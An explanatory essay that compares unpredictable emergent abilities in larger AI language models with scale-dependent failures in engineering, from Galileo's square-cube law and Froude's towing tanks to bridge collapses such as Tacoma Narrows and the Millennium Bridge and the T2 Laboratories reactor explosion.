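# Emergent abilities in larger AI models compared with new failure mechanisms in scaled-up engineering

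## The question, and what scale means in each field

Scaling up a system means building a larger version of something that already works. Engineers have done this for centuries with ships, bridges and chemical plants, and AI developers have done it since the late 2010s with language models, which are programs that learn to predict text. In both fields, the larger version has sometimes behaved in ways the smaller one did not. Shipwrights in Galileo's Venice knew that a big hull, unlike a small boat, could break apart under its own weight at launch, according to a passage reproduced in Fowler's *Galileo on Scaling*. Language models could hardly add three-digit numbers until they reached a certain size, and then their scores jumped, according to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University.

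The breaking hull is an example of a scale-dependent failure mechanism, one that is absent or negligible in a small version of a system and decisive in a large one. The sudden skill at addition is an example of an emergent ability, one that larger models have, smaller models lack, and nobody would have predicted by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. The two look alike, and both raise doubts about how far tests on small versions can be trusted. A harder question is whether AI is less predictable than the other things engineers build, or whether people have simply studied it for less time. Galileo explained the breaking hull almost four hundred years ago, whereas the first influential scaling laws for language models date from 2020.

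### What grows

Scale is the size of a system on a stated measure, and the measure depends on the system. For a bridge it is span, and for a reactor or an oil tanker it is volume. For a power grid it is the number of connected generators, and the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of generators. Ten generators form 45 pairs, and twenty form 190.

Developers can scale up a language model by giving it more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), training it on more data, or using more compute, measured in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations). These usually rise together. OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 had about ten times the parameters and ten times the data of its predecessor, GPT, and Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) credits the increase with a qualitatively new ability to write long, coherent texts. A shipwright can at least imagine doubling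 a hull and changing nothing else, but AI developers seldom compare models that differ only in scale, because they also change their methods from one model to the next.

### The square-cube law

A cube with sides of one metre has a surface area of 6 square metres and a volume of 1 cubic metre. If every length doubles, the surface area grows fourfold, to 24 square metres, while the volume grows eightfold, to 8 cubic metres, and so does the weight. At ten times the original length, the surface area is a hundred times larger and the weight a thousand times larger. This relation is called the square-cube law. Surface area and weight were both present from the start, but they grow at different rates, so an effect too small to notice at one size can dominate at another.

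Galileo worked out the consequences for strength in *Two New Sciences*, published in 1638. Huffman's *Mathematical Treasure* explains that the two sciences are the strength of materials and kinematics, the study of motion. Galileo wrote the book as a conversation, in which a character called Sagredo argues that size makes no difference in geometry, since a large circle has the same properties as a small one. A large machine with the same proportions as a sound small one should therefore be just as sound. Salviati, who speaks for Galileo, replies that machines are made of matter, and that even if the matter were perfect, the larger machine would be weaker for its size.

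The proof compares two rates of growth. A beam or a rope resists a pull through the fibres in its cross-section, and the number of fibres grows with the area of that section. Its weight grows with its volume. For bodies of the same material and shape, with length L and the sign ∝ for "in proportion to":

weight ∝ L³, strength ∝ L², and so weight ÷ strength ∝ L

If a body doubles in every dimension, each unit of its strength has to support twice as much of its own weight. Bending also involves leverage, but leverage increases in the same proportion for the weight and for the fibres resisting it, so the result is the same.

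Galileo went on to prove that among beams of one material and shape, exactly one size can just barely hold itself up. Every larger beam breaks under its own weight, and every smaller one has strength to spare. An engineer can calculate that size from a small specimen. If a beam one metre long uses a twentieth of its strength to hold itself up, a beam of the same material and shape will reach its limit at twenty metres. This limit is a threshold, the value of a steadily changing quantity at which a system's behaviour changes abruptly. Here the quantity is the ratio of weight to strength, which rises evenly with the beam's length until the beam breaks.

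Changing the material, proportions or surroundings moves the limit. Galileo sketched a bone three times the normal length and thick enough to serve an animal of that size, and it looks grotesque. Whales can outgrow land animals because water carries their weight. Water also supports a ship's hull once it leaves the slipway, and Salviati suspects that a very big ship, safe at sea under a full cargo, would fall apart on dry land.

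The same arithmetic applies to heat, because a reacting liquid produces heat throughout its volume but loses it through the walls of its vessel. This is relevant to the 2007 explosion of the T2 Laboratories reactor in Florida.

### Dimensionless numbers and the towing tank

If size changes the balance between competing effects, a faithful small-scale test has to restore that balance. William Froude, an English engineer born in 1810, faced this problem when Isambard Kingdom Brunel asked him to study ships moving under power. According to the University of Houston, he turned to models because the waves a hull raises were far too complex to calculate, and nobody could afford to build twenty ships to find the best one.

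A model towed at the full speed of the ship raises the wrong waves. What matters for waves is how the hull's speed compares with the effect of gravity on water at the hull's own size, and the Froude number expresses that comparison:

Froude number = v ÷ √(gL)

Here v is speed, g the acceleration due to gravity and L the length of the hull. The units cancel, so this is a dimensionless number, a ratio of competing effects, and systems of different size with the same value behave alike. Between 1863 and 1867 Froude showed that a model corresponds to a ship only when speed varies with the square root of length. He called this the law of comparison. He presented it to the British Institution of Naval Architects in 1874 (U.S. Naval Institute, 1907). According to San Diego State University's *Origin of the Froude Number*, he did not devise the number that bears his name.

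A ship 100 metres long travelling at 10 metres per second has a Froude number of about 0.32. A model 4 metres long is 25 times shorter, so the experimenter tows it √25 = 5 times more slowly, at 2 metres per second, to give it the same Froude number. Scientific American's *Simple Explanation of Model Basin Methods* states that when the Froude numbers match, the resistance that obeys Froude's law grows as the cube of the length. The ship's wave resistance is therefore 25³, or 15,625, times the model's, so 10 newtons on the model means about 156,000 newtons on the ship. Froude checked his method by having a full-sized naval vessel, the *Greyhound*, towed, and the measured resistance agreed with his prediction.

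Friction between water and hull follows a different dimensionless number, which involves the water's viscosity, and to match that number the model would have to move faster than the ship. No small model in ordinary water can match both numbers. Naval architects therefore calculate the model's friction, subtract it from the total resistance, and scale up the remainder by Froude's law. This works only because they know there are two effects and which law each one follows.

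### Training, loss and scaling laws

A language model has no equivalent of the hull's drawings. Its parameters begin as random numbers, and training adjusts them step by step to make the model more likely to produce the desired output for a given input. Programmers write the procedure that makes these adjustments but do not write in facts or rules of grammar, so a new model's abilities are, as CSET puts it, "discovered, not designed".

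In pretraining, the first and longest-established stage, the model practises predicting the next piece of a text, which is a word or part of a word. Loss is its average error at this task, so lower is better. It is usually calculated from the probability the model gave to the piece that came next. If that probability was one half, the loss on that piece is 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2; if it was one quarter, the loss is 1.39, the natural logarithm of 4. A model that was certain and right would have a loss of zero. Some researchers prefer to report perplexity, which reverses the logarithm. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is on average as unsure as someone choosing among four equally likely continuations. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) treats the two measures as equivalent.

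A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss, or a test score, to model size, data or compute. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used form, which in the customary letters reads:

L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data. E is the error that no amount of scale removes, because text is partly unpredictable and a sentence can continue in several reasonable ways. The second term is the error from having too few parameters, and it shrinks as a power of N. The third is the error from having too little data, and it shrinks as a power of D. With an illustrative exponent α of 0.3, multiplying the number of parameters by ten halves the second term but doesn't change the third. Enlarging the model without adding data therefore soon brings very little improvement.

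Compute depends on both the number of parameters and the amount of data, because the model processes every piece of the data during training. Lourie and colleagues count six FLOPs per parameter per piece of text, so a model with a billion parameters trained on 20 billion pieces of text needs 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. If a developer divides a compute budget C between parameters and data in the best way, the part of the loss above the floor is proportional to C^(−αβ/(α+β)). When α and β are both 0.3, ten times the compute reduces that part of the loss by about 29 per cent.

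Galileo took his exponents, 2 and 3, from geometry, whereas researchers obtain the five constants of the scaling law by training models of several sizes and fitting a curve to the results. The curve is still useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that loss can be used to forecast a model's strength after pretraining.

However, pretraining loss leaves out a great deal, including everything a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward it for solving problems, writing working code or behaving as they wish. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss on the figures OpenAI published in November 2026, although almost three years separate them. Progress in between came mostly from the later stages of training. Ivanov,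 in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, measured this for open-weight models, whose parameters are public. Among those with the same perplexity, scores on a broad index of capabilities rose about 52 per cent as fast as the scores of the best open-weight models overall.

A scaling law also cannot predict when someone will build a model of a given size, even if it predicts the loss at that size exactly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examined the same OpenAI figures, which cover 13 models, and found that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

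### Benchmarks

Most users care whether a model can do a task, not how well it predicts the next word. Researchers measure this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems with a scoring rule. A well-known one, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice questions on which random guessing earns 25 per cent. Understanding AI reports scores of 32.4 per cent for GPT-2, 43.9 for GPT-3, 86.4 for GPT-4 and 90.2 for GPT-4.1 in 2025. Scores then more or less stopped rising, because about 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors and a model cannot legitimately score much above 93. A benchmark can distinguish between models only when their scores fall between the guessing rate and the ceiling.

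Loss tends to fall smoothly as models grow, but the benchmark score on a particular task may stay flat and then leap, as it did for addition, or may even get worse. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier study in which as few as 39 per cent of tasks scaled reliably. Researchers can therefore forecast loss well and still forecast a model's abilities poorly.

### Three things that "predictable" can mean

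Predicting onset means saying at what scale a specific effect will appear. For example, a host who has often had six friends to dinner and is now planning a party for sixty may know that guests in a crowded room end up shouting over one another, but not how many guests it takes. Galileo could predict onset for a beam. For a language model, this would mean saying in advance at what loss it will manage a given task. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of AI, as complaining when OpenAI published its loss figures that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

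The host also knows that people warm a room, and wants to know how hot it will be with sixty of them in it. The effect is certain, and the host is predicting its strength. Froude's method predicts the strength of wave resistance in the same way, and a scaling law predicts the level of loss. Some AI abilities have surprised people by their strength. In April 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described a new general-purpose model from the AI company Anthropic as "strikingly capable" at computer security. Anthropic had not trained it on security tasks, and *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* traces the skill to training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. But people had been watching for such a skill. The British government's AI Security Institute had tracked AI performance in this area since 2023, and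 its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, judged the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

On the night of the party, three hired coffee urns on one circuit blow the fuse. Dinner for six had never needed an urn, and the host had thought carefully about noise and heat but not about the wiring. Foreseeing the blown fuse would have meant predicting an effect nobody had named, and extrapolation can't do that because there are no measurements to extend. CSET makes the same point about AI, that nobody can predict a capability that nobody thought to measure. Once somebody has named an effect, people can ask when it begins and how strong it is, as Galileo did with the shipwrights' warning. Until then, even an excellent test may miss it. For example, towing a model hull in a tank gives an accurate figure for wave resistance but doesn't show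 whether the full-sized hull will hold together on the slipway.

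## Bridges that failed from effects too small to matter in shorter ones

Bridge designers have several times checked for everything that had caused trouble before, only for something else to bring the bridge down. In 1977 Paul Sibly, a doctoral student at the University of London, and his adviser A. C. Walker argued that such collapses follow a pattern. According to Brady, a forensic engineer, they examined 143 accidents and picked out those in which a well-established type of bridge had suddenly failed. In early examples of each type, some factor mattered so little that designers could ignore it. As they built larger examples, its effect grew until it determined whether the bridge stood. The engineers had provided all the strength that the accepted method required, but the bridges collapsed because of what Sibly and Walker called "the unwitting introduction of a new type of behaviour".

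Sibly and Walker also thought that, over a run of successes, designers forget why a method works and where it applies, until somebody extends it too far. *Analysis of Structural Failures* (Blockley, 1977), published the same year, assessed 23 major structural accidents and found that human error of one kind or another was the dominant cause. The two explanations are compatible, since forgetting a method's limits is an error. But a careless designer can bring down a small bridge as easily as a large one, so Sibly and Walker's thesis also requires that the same practice had been safe at a smaller size.

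### Buckling at the Dee and at Quebec

If you press on the ends of a plastic ruler, it bows sideways long before the plastic crushes. Engineers call this buckling. A straight strut buckles when the stress in it, which is the force on each unit of its cross-section, reaches

σ = π²E ÷ (L/r)²

where E is the stiffness of the material, L the length of the strut and r a measure of its thickness. The ratio L/r is a dimensionless number. If a designer doubles the length of a strut without thickening it, it buckles at a quarter of the stress. If the designer enlarges it in exact proportion, it buckles at the same stress as before, but by the square-cube law the stress from the bridge's own weight has doubled. The margin against buckling shrinks in both cases, and a designer who checks only whether the material will crush or snap will not notice.

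Foundries in the 1840s seldom cast iron beams longer than about 30 feet. To cross wider gaps, railway engineers joined beams end to end and added wrought-iron ties for extra strength. The railway bridge over the River Dee at Chester, built under Robert Stephenson, was the longest of this type, with a span of almost 100 feet. It collapsed in 1847, just after workers had spread a load of gravel on it. The top edge of a loaded beam is in compression, and in a long, narrow beam that edge can bow sideways and twist the whole beam over. A short, thick beam breaks before it twists, so designers of short bridges could safely ignore the effect. The Dee bridge's beams did twist, and the ties meant to strengthen them contributed by compressing and bending them.

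Henry Petroski, an engineer and historian at Duke University, writes in American Scientist (2004) that the government inspector who passed the bridge in 1846 opposed this form of construction. The inspector came close to admitting that he had approved the bridge because so many similar ones seemed to be working.

The Quebec Bridge was a cantilever bridge, with two arms extending towards each other from opposite sides of the river. Its 1,800-foot main span would have been the longest of its kind, almost 100 feet longer than that of Scotland's Forth Bridge. In August 1907, during construction, members in compression buckled and the bridge fell, killing 75 of the 86 workers on it. Poor materials do not explain the collapse. Invention & Technology's *How Engineers Lose Touch* recounts that *Engineering News* published an inspection of the wreck a week later, in which its reporter found the material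 excellent.

The Quebec Bridge, like the Dee bridge, is a good example of a failure from effects too small to matter in shorter bridges. Its designers underestimated its own weight, the load that grows fastest with size, and knew too little about how such large compression members behave. Smaller cantilevers weighed less and had stockier members, so approximating either effect did no harm. Plates in the compressed members bent visibly for weeks before the collapse, but the consulting engineer, Theodore Cooper, never visited the site, and the principal designer, Peter Szlapka, who did visit, lacked the field experience to interpret the signs. A royal commission blamed disorganised work and too little respect for the size of the structure.

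### The Tay as a hard case

The Tay Bridge at Dundee fits this pattern much less well. It was the longest bridge in the world when it was completed in 1878, but its length came from having many spans, none longer than engineers had already built. During a storm in December 1879, its highest and longest girders fell into the estuary with a train carrying 75 passengers.

The neglected effect in the Tay Bridge was wind from the side. Its designer, Thomas Bouch, had assumed a maximum wind force barely a fifth of what may have struck the bridge the night it fell. On a low, heavy bridge this might never have mattered, because wind has little leverage on short piers and the bridge's weight holds it down. But the Tay's high girders stood on tall iron piers in an open estuary. If scale means height rather than span, wind had arguably gone from a secondary effect to a primary one.

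Bad construction is a strong rival explanation for the Tay Bridge's collapse. Lewis and Reynolds (2002), in *Forensic engineering*, examined enlarged photographs of the wreck. According to Petroski's summary, they saw many broken lugs, the fittings that held the bracing bars. The structure had probably been loose and had rocked under passing trains until repeated strain cracked the lugs. The president of the court of inquiry had called the bridge "badly designed, badly constructed, and badly maintained". Loose bracing is a warning of poor upkeep, and a lower bridge in the same condition might have fallen too. The Tay is therefore weak evidence for Sibly's thesis, which he built on only four cases.

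### Length, slenderness and wind at Tacoma Narrows

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State, a suspension bridge with a main span of more than half a mile, broke up in a 42-mile-per-hour wind in 1940. Two suspension bridges with longer spans, including the George Washington Bridge in New York, stayed up, so length alone does not explain the collapse. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge was far more slender. Its span was 72 times its width, more than twice the ratio of the George Washington Bridge, and its deck weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot, compared with 31,000 for the George Washington Bridge.

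A steady wind can destroy such a deck without gusting in time with its motion. When the deck twists slightly and its windward edge lifts, the wind meets it at a different angle, so the force on it changes, and keeps changing as the deck swings back. If this changing force acts in the direction the deck is already turning, the wind adds energy on every swing, while friction in the structure removes it. For small swings, both amounts grow with the square of the swing, so their ratio depends on the wind speed and not on the size of the swing. Below a critical speed every disturbance dies away, and above it every disturbance grows. Engineers call this self-excited motion, or flutter, because the deck's own movement produces the force that keeps it going.

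The dimensionless number that matters here is

U ÷ (fB)

where U is the wind speed, f the number of times the deck twists per second and B its width. Tacoma's deck was about 12 metres wide and twisted about once every five seconds in a wind of 19 metres per second, which gives a value of about 8. For a deck twice as wide that twisted twice as fast, the value in the same wind would have been 2. Lengthening a span raises the number, because a longer deck twists more slowly. Narrowing the deck also raises it, and so does leaving out the trusses that stiffen it. Leon Moisseiff, who designed Tacoma and wanted a light, slender deck for its looks, combined a long span with both of these.

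Wind blew down many of the first suspension bridges, and Brady dates these failures back to 1818. British engineers responded with radically new and often very expensive designs, according to NASA (2013), whereas John Roebling, who later designed the Brooklyn Bridge, studied the failed bridges. He and his contemporaries stiffened their decks with trusses and extra ties. These worked so well that by the 1900s, Sibly and Walker found, failure from wind seemed very unlikely. Later designers left out Roebling's diagonal stays, which they judged redundant, and eventually the trusses too.

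The thesis therefore needs amending to fit Tacoma, because the failure mechanism had been present in small suspension bridges from the start. Roebling's generation suppressed it, and their successors removed the protection because they had never seen what it prevented. They had warnings in the 1930s, when the Golden Gate Bridge undulated slightly in the wind and the Thousand Islands Bridge oscillated enough to endanger it. Engineers added cables to several bridges but disagreed about where to run them, since nobody fully understood the motion. The investigation concluded that Tacoma had met the accepted practice of its day. The replacement bridge had stiffening trusses.

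### The thirty-year cycle

The four bridges fell in 1847, 1879, 1907 and 1940. In 1970 two bridges made of steel box girders, which are hollow beams of welded plate, collapsed during construction at Milford Haven in Wales and in Melbourne. According to Firth's *Learning from history*, four people died at Milford Haven and 35 in Melbourne. These dates are 32, 28, 33 and 30 years apart. Sibly and Walker offered this regularity as a point for discussion more than as a serious finding. They suggested that thirty years may be long enough for one generation of engineers to lose touch with the next.

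Four gaps make a very small sample, and the authors selected the cases from a much larger collection of accidents. It is also hard to see why forgetting would recur at such regular intervals across bridge types that came into use at different dates. A prediction is a fairer test, and Petroski made one in the early 1990s. According to the Geophysical Institute's *Bridge into Troubled Waters*, he expected a major cable-stayed bridge, in which straight cables run from a tower directly to the deck, to fail catastrophically around 2000. Designers were building this type with ever longer spans, and the cables had begun to vibrate, by as much as four feet on one bridge in China. Yet no completed cable-stayed bridge collapsed.

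In 2004 Petroski argued in American Scientist that footbridges had continued the cycle instead. The Passerelle Solférino in Paris, which opened in 1999, and the London Millennium Bridge, which opened in 2000, swayed so much that the authorities closed them within days. The swaying came from an effect that designers of earlier footbridges had safely ignored. This is a good example of what Sibly and Walker described, but it is weak evidence for the cycle, because neither bridge fell and the forecast had named a different type of bridge. When a highway bridge in Minneapolis collapsed in 2007, Petroski told Discover that the date "might still be in the range" (*The man who predicted the bridge collapse kind of*, 2007), though he later excluded that collapse because its cause was undersized plates. A prediction that fits so many outcomes is hard to refute. Crowds had also been making bridges sway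 for decades before 2000. The thesis that bridges can fail from effects too small to matter in earlier designs does not depend on the cycle.

### How a crowd removes a bridge's damping

The Millennium Bridge is a 333-metre footbridge across the Thames with three spans. It is very shallow for a suspension bridge, with cables that sag only 2.3 metres over the 144-metre centre span. On 10 June 2000, its opening day, as many as 2,000 people were on it at once, and the deck began to swing from side to side. The swinging died down whenever the crowd thinned or stood still. At its worst, people held on to the balustrades, and the bridge closed on 12 June. Two engineers from Arup, which had designed the bridge, wrote in Ingenia's *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge* that its vertical movement was just as they had predicted.

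A person walking pushes down with each step and also slightly sideways, left with one foot and right with the other. The sideways push is about a tenth of the downward one, and designers assumed that in a crowd walking out of step these pushes would more or less cancel, as they do when the deck stays still. *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation* (Belykh, Bocian and colleagues, 2021) explains why they stop cancelling when the deck moves. If two walkers' steps mirror each other, their sideways pushes cancel exactly until the deck shifts to the left beneath them. Then one walker's leg leans further from the vertical and pushes harder sideways, while the other's comes closer to upright and pushes less. The difference between the two pushes acts to the left, in the direction the deck is already moving.

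A bridge left to itself stops swaying because it loses energy on every swing, mainly to friction, and engineers call this loss damping. Walkers whose pushes follow the motion of the deck put energy back, so each of them cancels a little of the damping. Arup's engineers measured the effect in tests with crowds and found that the average push per person was proportional to the sideways speed of the deck:

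F = kV

with k equal to about 300 newtons for each metre per second.

The critical number of walkers follows by setting the energy they add equal to the energy the bridge loses. Let M be the mass that takes part in the sway, f the number of sways per second, and c the damping as a fraction of the amount that would stop the deck from oscillating at all. The damping then resists motion with a force of 4πcfM for each unit of speed. A walker in the middle of the span cancels k of this, and a walker beside a pier, where the deck hardly moves, cancels almost nothing. For an evenly spread crowd on a span that sways in the shape of half a sine wave, the average is k/2. N walkers cancel all the damping when Nk/2 = 4πcfM, and so

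N = 8πcfM ÷ k

This formula comes from *The London Millennium Footbridge* (Dallard, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2001). *Footbridge Design for Synchronous Lateral Excitation* (Low and Burnton, 2004) generalizes it to spans that sway in other shapes.

Strogatz, Abrams and colleagues (2005), in *Crowd synchrony on the Millennium Bridge*, modelled the sway with a mass of 113,000 kilograms, a frequency of 1.03 sways per second and damping of 0.75 per cent. With those values the formula gives

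N = 8π × 0.0075 × 1.03 × 113,000 ÷ 300 ≈ 73

### What the crowd tests found

Arup also tested directly for the critical number of walkers. The bridge's north span had room for perhaps 700 people. The engineers had people walk back and forth along it in time with its natural sway, and added walkers in steps. Newland, who advised the trust that had funded the bridge, reports in *Vibration of the London Millennium Footbridge* that the deck's movement increased only slightly until 166 people were walking. The movement then grew so violently that the engineers stopped the test.

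The measured figure is more than twice the 73 calculated above. Part of the gap may arise because the formula gives the number of people needed to sustain the sway, which can be lower than the number on the bridge when it starts. Low and Burnton say that in the tests the sway did not always begin as soon as the crowd passed the limit, as if it needed a trigger such as a puff of wind. The damping is also uncertain. Belykh and colleagues used the same mass with a damping about 2.7 times as high, which would raise the answer to 195. The formula shows how the limit depends on mass, frequency and damping, but its result is only as accurate as the damping figure, which designers rarely know before the bridge is built.

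Newland points out that net damping falls in proportion to the number of walkers, but the sway does not change proportionally. The table gives an example of a deck that sways 1.03 times a second and has damping of 0.75 per cent when empty, which 166 walkers cancel.

| Walkers | Net damping | What happens to a small sway |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75% | Halves every 14 seconds |
| 83 | 0.38% | Halves every 29 seconds |
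| 150 | 0.07% | Halves every two and a half minutes |
| 166 | 0 | Neither grows nor fades |
| 180 | −0.06% | Doubles about every three minutes |
| 250 | −0.38% | Doubles every 28 seconds |

The deck's movement would change little between crowds of 50, 100 and 150 walkers, so an observer who measured only that would expect little change at 200. Measuring how quickly the sway faded would show a steady decline in damping across the same three crowds, and extending that straight line would give the number of walkers at which damping runs out. The sway starts abruptly even though damping declines steadily, much as a language model's test score can jump while its loss falls smoothly. Arup's engineers concluded in Ingenia that good behaviour under a smaller crowd is no guide to behaviour at the critical number.

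Arup fixed the bridge by adding damping rather than stiffness, since the centre span would have had to be at least nine times as stiff to leave the dangerous range. The engineers installed 37 viscous dampers, which work like a car's shock absorbers, and more than 50 tuned masses that absorb vibration, to raise the sideways damping from 1 per cent or less to between 15 and 20 per cent. By the formula, twenty times the damping allows twenty times as many people, which is more than the deck can hold. On 30 January 2002, 2,000 people walked across at three different speeds, and the movement was typically less than a sixth of the agreed limit.

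### What had grown, and who had seen it before

Length mattered on the Millennium Bridge mainly because longer spans sway at lower frequencies. The bridge's three spans have similar decks and cables, but their lowest sideways frequencies were 1.05 sways per second for the 81-metre span, 0.77 for the 108-metre span and 0.49 for the 144-metre span. On opening day, the two longer spans had more episodes of swaying. Arup put the upper limit for the effect at about 1.3 sways per second, because people rarely walk fast enough to cause quicker swaying. If the trend across the three spans continued, a similar span shorter than about 65 metres would have been above that limit. A longer span also weighs more, which raises the critical number of pedestrians, but it has room for proportionately more people, so the extra weight gives no protection.

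Length is still not essential, since Low and Burnton warn that a short walkway on flexible piers can sway in the same way. Damping had also been falling for reasons unrelated to span. Živanović, Pavić and Reynolds (2005), in *Vibration serviceability of footbridges under human-induced excitation*, report that engineers in the mid-1940s assumed a bridge would have at least 1.6 per cent damping. Modern steel bridges often have 0.5 per cent or less, because newer construction methods leave less friction in the structure. Other things being equal, that reduction cuts the number of people needed to start the swaying by more than two thirds, and it would not appear in drawings of the bridge.

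The effect had been reported before 2000. A German footbridge at Erlach had swayed strongly under 300 to 400 people, according to a report from 1972. Demonstrators set Auckland Harbour Bridge swinging in 1975, and Japanese engineers described a case at Toda Park in 1993. Most practising designers did not know of these accounts, and none of the accounts measured the force per person, so nobody could have calculated when the swaying would begin. At the Solférino, engineers had 150 people dance on the bridge to a beat chosen to expose any weakness. The bridge passed, then swayed on its opening day. Dancing in time tests for resonance with a rhythm, but the swaying depends on how people keep their balance on a moving deck.

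### Whether walkers must fall into step

Arup's own explanation was that when the deck happens to move slightly, people find it more comfortable to walk in time with the movement. Their pushes then line up, the movement grows, and more people fall into step. Strogatz and colleagues built a mathematical model on this idea, and the bridge became a standard example of synchronisation, in which many independent rhythms come to match.

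Four days after London's Millennium Bridge opened, the physicist Brian Josephson wrote that the problem had little to do with walking in step. He compared it to several people standing up at once in a small boat, where each person's efforts to balance make the rocking worse. In 2003, a crowd leaving a balloon festival set Bristol's Clifton Suspension Bridge swaying at two frequencies at once, neither of which matched the average walking rate. In *Foot Force Models of Crowd Dynamics on a Wobbly Bridge*, Belykh, Jeter and Belykh (2016) still thought that walkers had to fall into step with the bridge's motion for a large sway to develop, but suspected that something else started it.

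In 2021, Belykh and colleagues reviewed almost 30 bridges that had swayed under crowds and found scant evidence of people walking in step. The best estimate for any bridge was about a fifth of the crowd. The researchers then ran three versions of a bridge simulation, adding one walker at a time. In the first, walkers could not change the timing of their steps. In the second they adjusted it slightly, and in the third they tended strongly to fall into step. In every version, the large sway began when net damping reached zero. Walkers who could fall into step did so afterwards, because the deck was already moving.

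These are simulations that depend on an assumption about how people keep their balance. Walkers feed energy into the bridge if they place their feet according to their speed relative to the ground, but they can take energy out if they go by their speed relative to the moving deck. Laboratory tests with virtual reality give some support to the first rule, and Arup had measured a loss of damping on the real bridge. Falling into step may still make a sway much worse once it has begun.

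Arup's formula still works under this explanation, because it uses only the measured force on a moving deck, whatever the cause. The cause matters for bridges unlike those in the tests. On a deck that sways 0.4 times a second, people would have to walk at less than half their normal pace to keep in time. A designer who thought that people must synchronise before a bridge starts to sway could conclude that such a bridge needs no dampers. Belykh and colleagues warn that this would be dangerous, because a crowd walking normally can make it sway.

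## Reactors and oil tankers whose volume outgrew their surface

The Millennium Bridge swayed when walkers put energy into the deck faster than damping removed it. A chemical reactor can fail in a similar way when a reaction produces heat faster than the reactor loses it, a failure mechanism engineers call thermal runaway. Many industrial reactions give off heat, and a larger vessel loses it less easily because of the square-cube law.

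### How a reaction runs away

The walls of a cooled vessel remove heat in proportion to how much warmer the liquid is than the coolant. The reaction's heat output rises much more steeply with temperature. As a rule of thumb, many reactions double in speed with every 10 degrees Celsius of warming, so 30 degrees multiplies the heat they produce by eight. According to the European Commission's *MAHBulletin* (2016), a runaway begins when the reaction produces heat faster than the equipment can remove it. The surplus heat warms the liquid, which speeds up the reaction and increases the surplus, until the ingredients run out or the vessel fails.

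The size at which this happens can be calculated. Let H be the heat that the whole batch would produce each second at the temperature of the coolant, A the area of the cooled wall, and U the heat that each unit of wall passes per second for each degree of difference. Let θ be the warming that multiplies the speed of the reaction by e, or 2.718. For a reaction that doubles every 10 degrees, θ is 14.4 degrees. When the liquid is D degrees warmer than the coolant,

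heat produced = H × e^(D/θ), heat removed = U × A × D

On a graph, the first is a curve that bends upwards and the second is a straight line. In a small vessel they cross twice. The liquid settles at the lower crossing, because any further warming increases the removal of heat more than its production. The upper crossing is a point of no return, beyond which production stays ahead. In a larger vessel the two crossings lie closer together, and at a certain size they meet, at D = θ. Putting that value into the two expressions and setting them equal gives

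H ÷ (UAθ) = 1 ÷ e ≈ 0.37

The left-hand side is dimensionless. H grows with the vessel's volume and A with its surface area, so the left-hand side grows in proportion to the vessel's length. The table shows values for a hypothetical reaction that starts at 0.05 in a one-litre vessel, assuming that larger vessels have the same shape and kind of wall.

| Volume | H ÷ (UAθ) | Liquid settles above coolant by | Runs away if pushed above coolant by |
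|---|---|---|---|
| 1 litre | 0.05 | 0.8°C | 65°C |
| 8 litres | 0.10 | 1.6°C | 52°C |
| 64 litres | 0.20 | 3.7°C | 37°C |
| 343 litres | 0.35 | 10.3°C | 19°C |
| 512 litres | 0.40 | never settles | always runs away |

The 512-litre vessel has no temperature at which it settles, but a chemist who recorded only the settled temperature in the one-litre vessel, and scaled the warming in proportion to the vessel's length, would expect about 6 degrees of warming. A chemist who measured how the reaction speeds up with temperature could calculate the size limit from the same litre of liquid, much as Galileo could calculate the longest beam from a short one. The calculation doesn't account for the ingredients being gradually used up, which can stop a real batch before it gets very hot. It also assumes that only one reaction is possible.

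### The explosion at T2 Laboratories

T2 Laboratories, a small company in Jacksonville, Florida, made a fuel additive called MCMT. In the first of three steps, molten sodium reacted with an organic liquid in the solvent diglyme, producing hydrogen and heat. One of the owners, a chemist, developed the recipe from old patents and ran about 110 test batches in a one-litre glass reactor in 2000 and 2001. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009), the mixture never exceeded 380°F (193°C) in these tests, and the chemist saw no extreme heating. The reactor occasionally needed heating but never cooling.

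The production reactor held 2,450 gallons, about 9,300 times as much. The cube root of 9,300 is 21, so a vessel of the same shape has about 1/21 as much surface per litre. Heat that had escaped unnoticed through the glass now stayed in the mixture. The first full-size batch, in January 2004, heated up unexpectedly during the first step, so T2 changed its procedure to cool the reactor at that stage. The fifth batch had a runaway reaction, and the tenth also became hotter than expected. T2 altered the recipe in each of the first ten batches instead of repeating one to find the cause. After the eleventh, it told its investors that production had started successfully.

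In July 2005, starting with batch 42, T2 made each batch a third larger. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found no record of further analysis, although the larger batches contained more energy and used the same vessel and cooling jacket. The increase was not enough by itself to cause an explosion, since T2 made 133 batches of that size before the one that exploded. The fire destroyed the later batch records, so it is unknown how many of those 133 came close to exploding.

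On 19 December 2007, during batch 175, the operator at T2 reported a cooling problem. Ten minutes later the reactor burst, and its contents exploded with the force of about 1,400 pounds of TNT. Four people died and 32 were injured. Investigators considered contamination, wrong quantities and overheating, and concluded that only a loss of cooling could credibly explain the runaway reaction. The cooling system had no backup, and a single stuck valve or blocked pipe could disable it. T2 replaced parts only after they failed, and a drain valve had failed at least once before.

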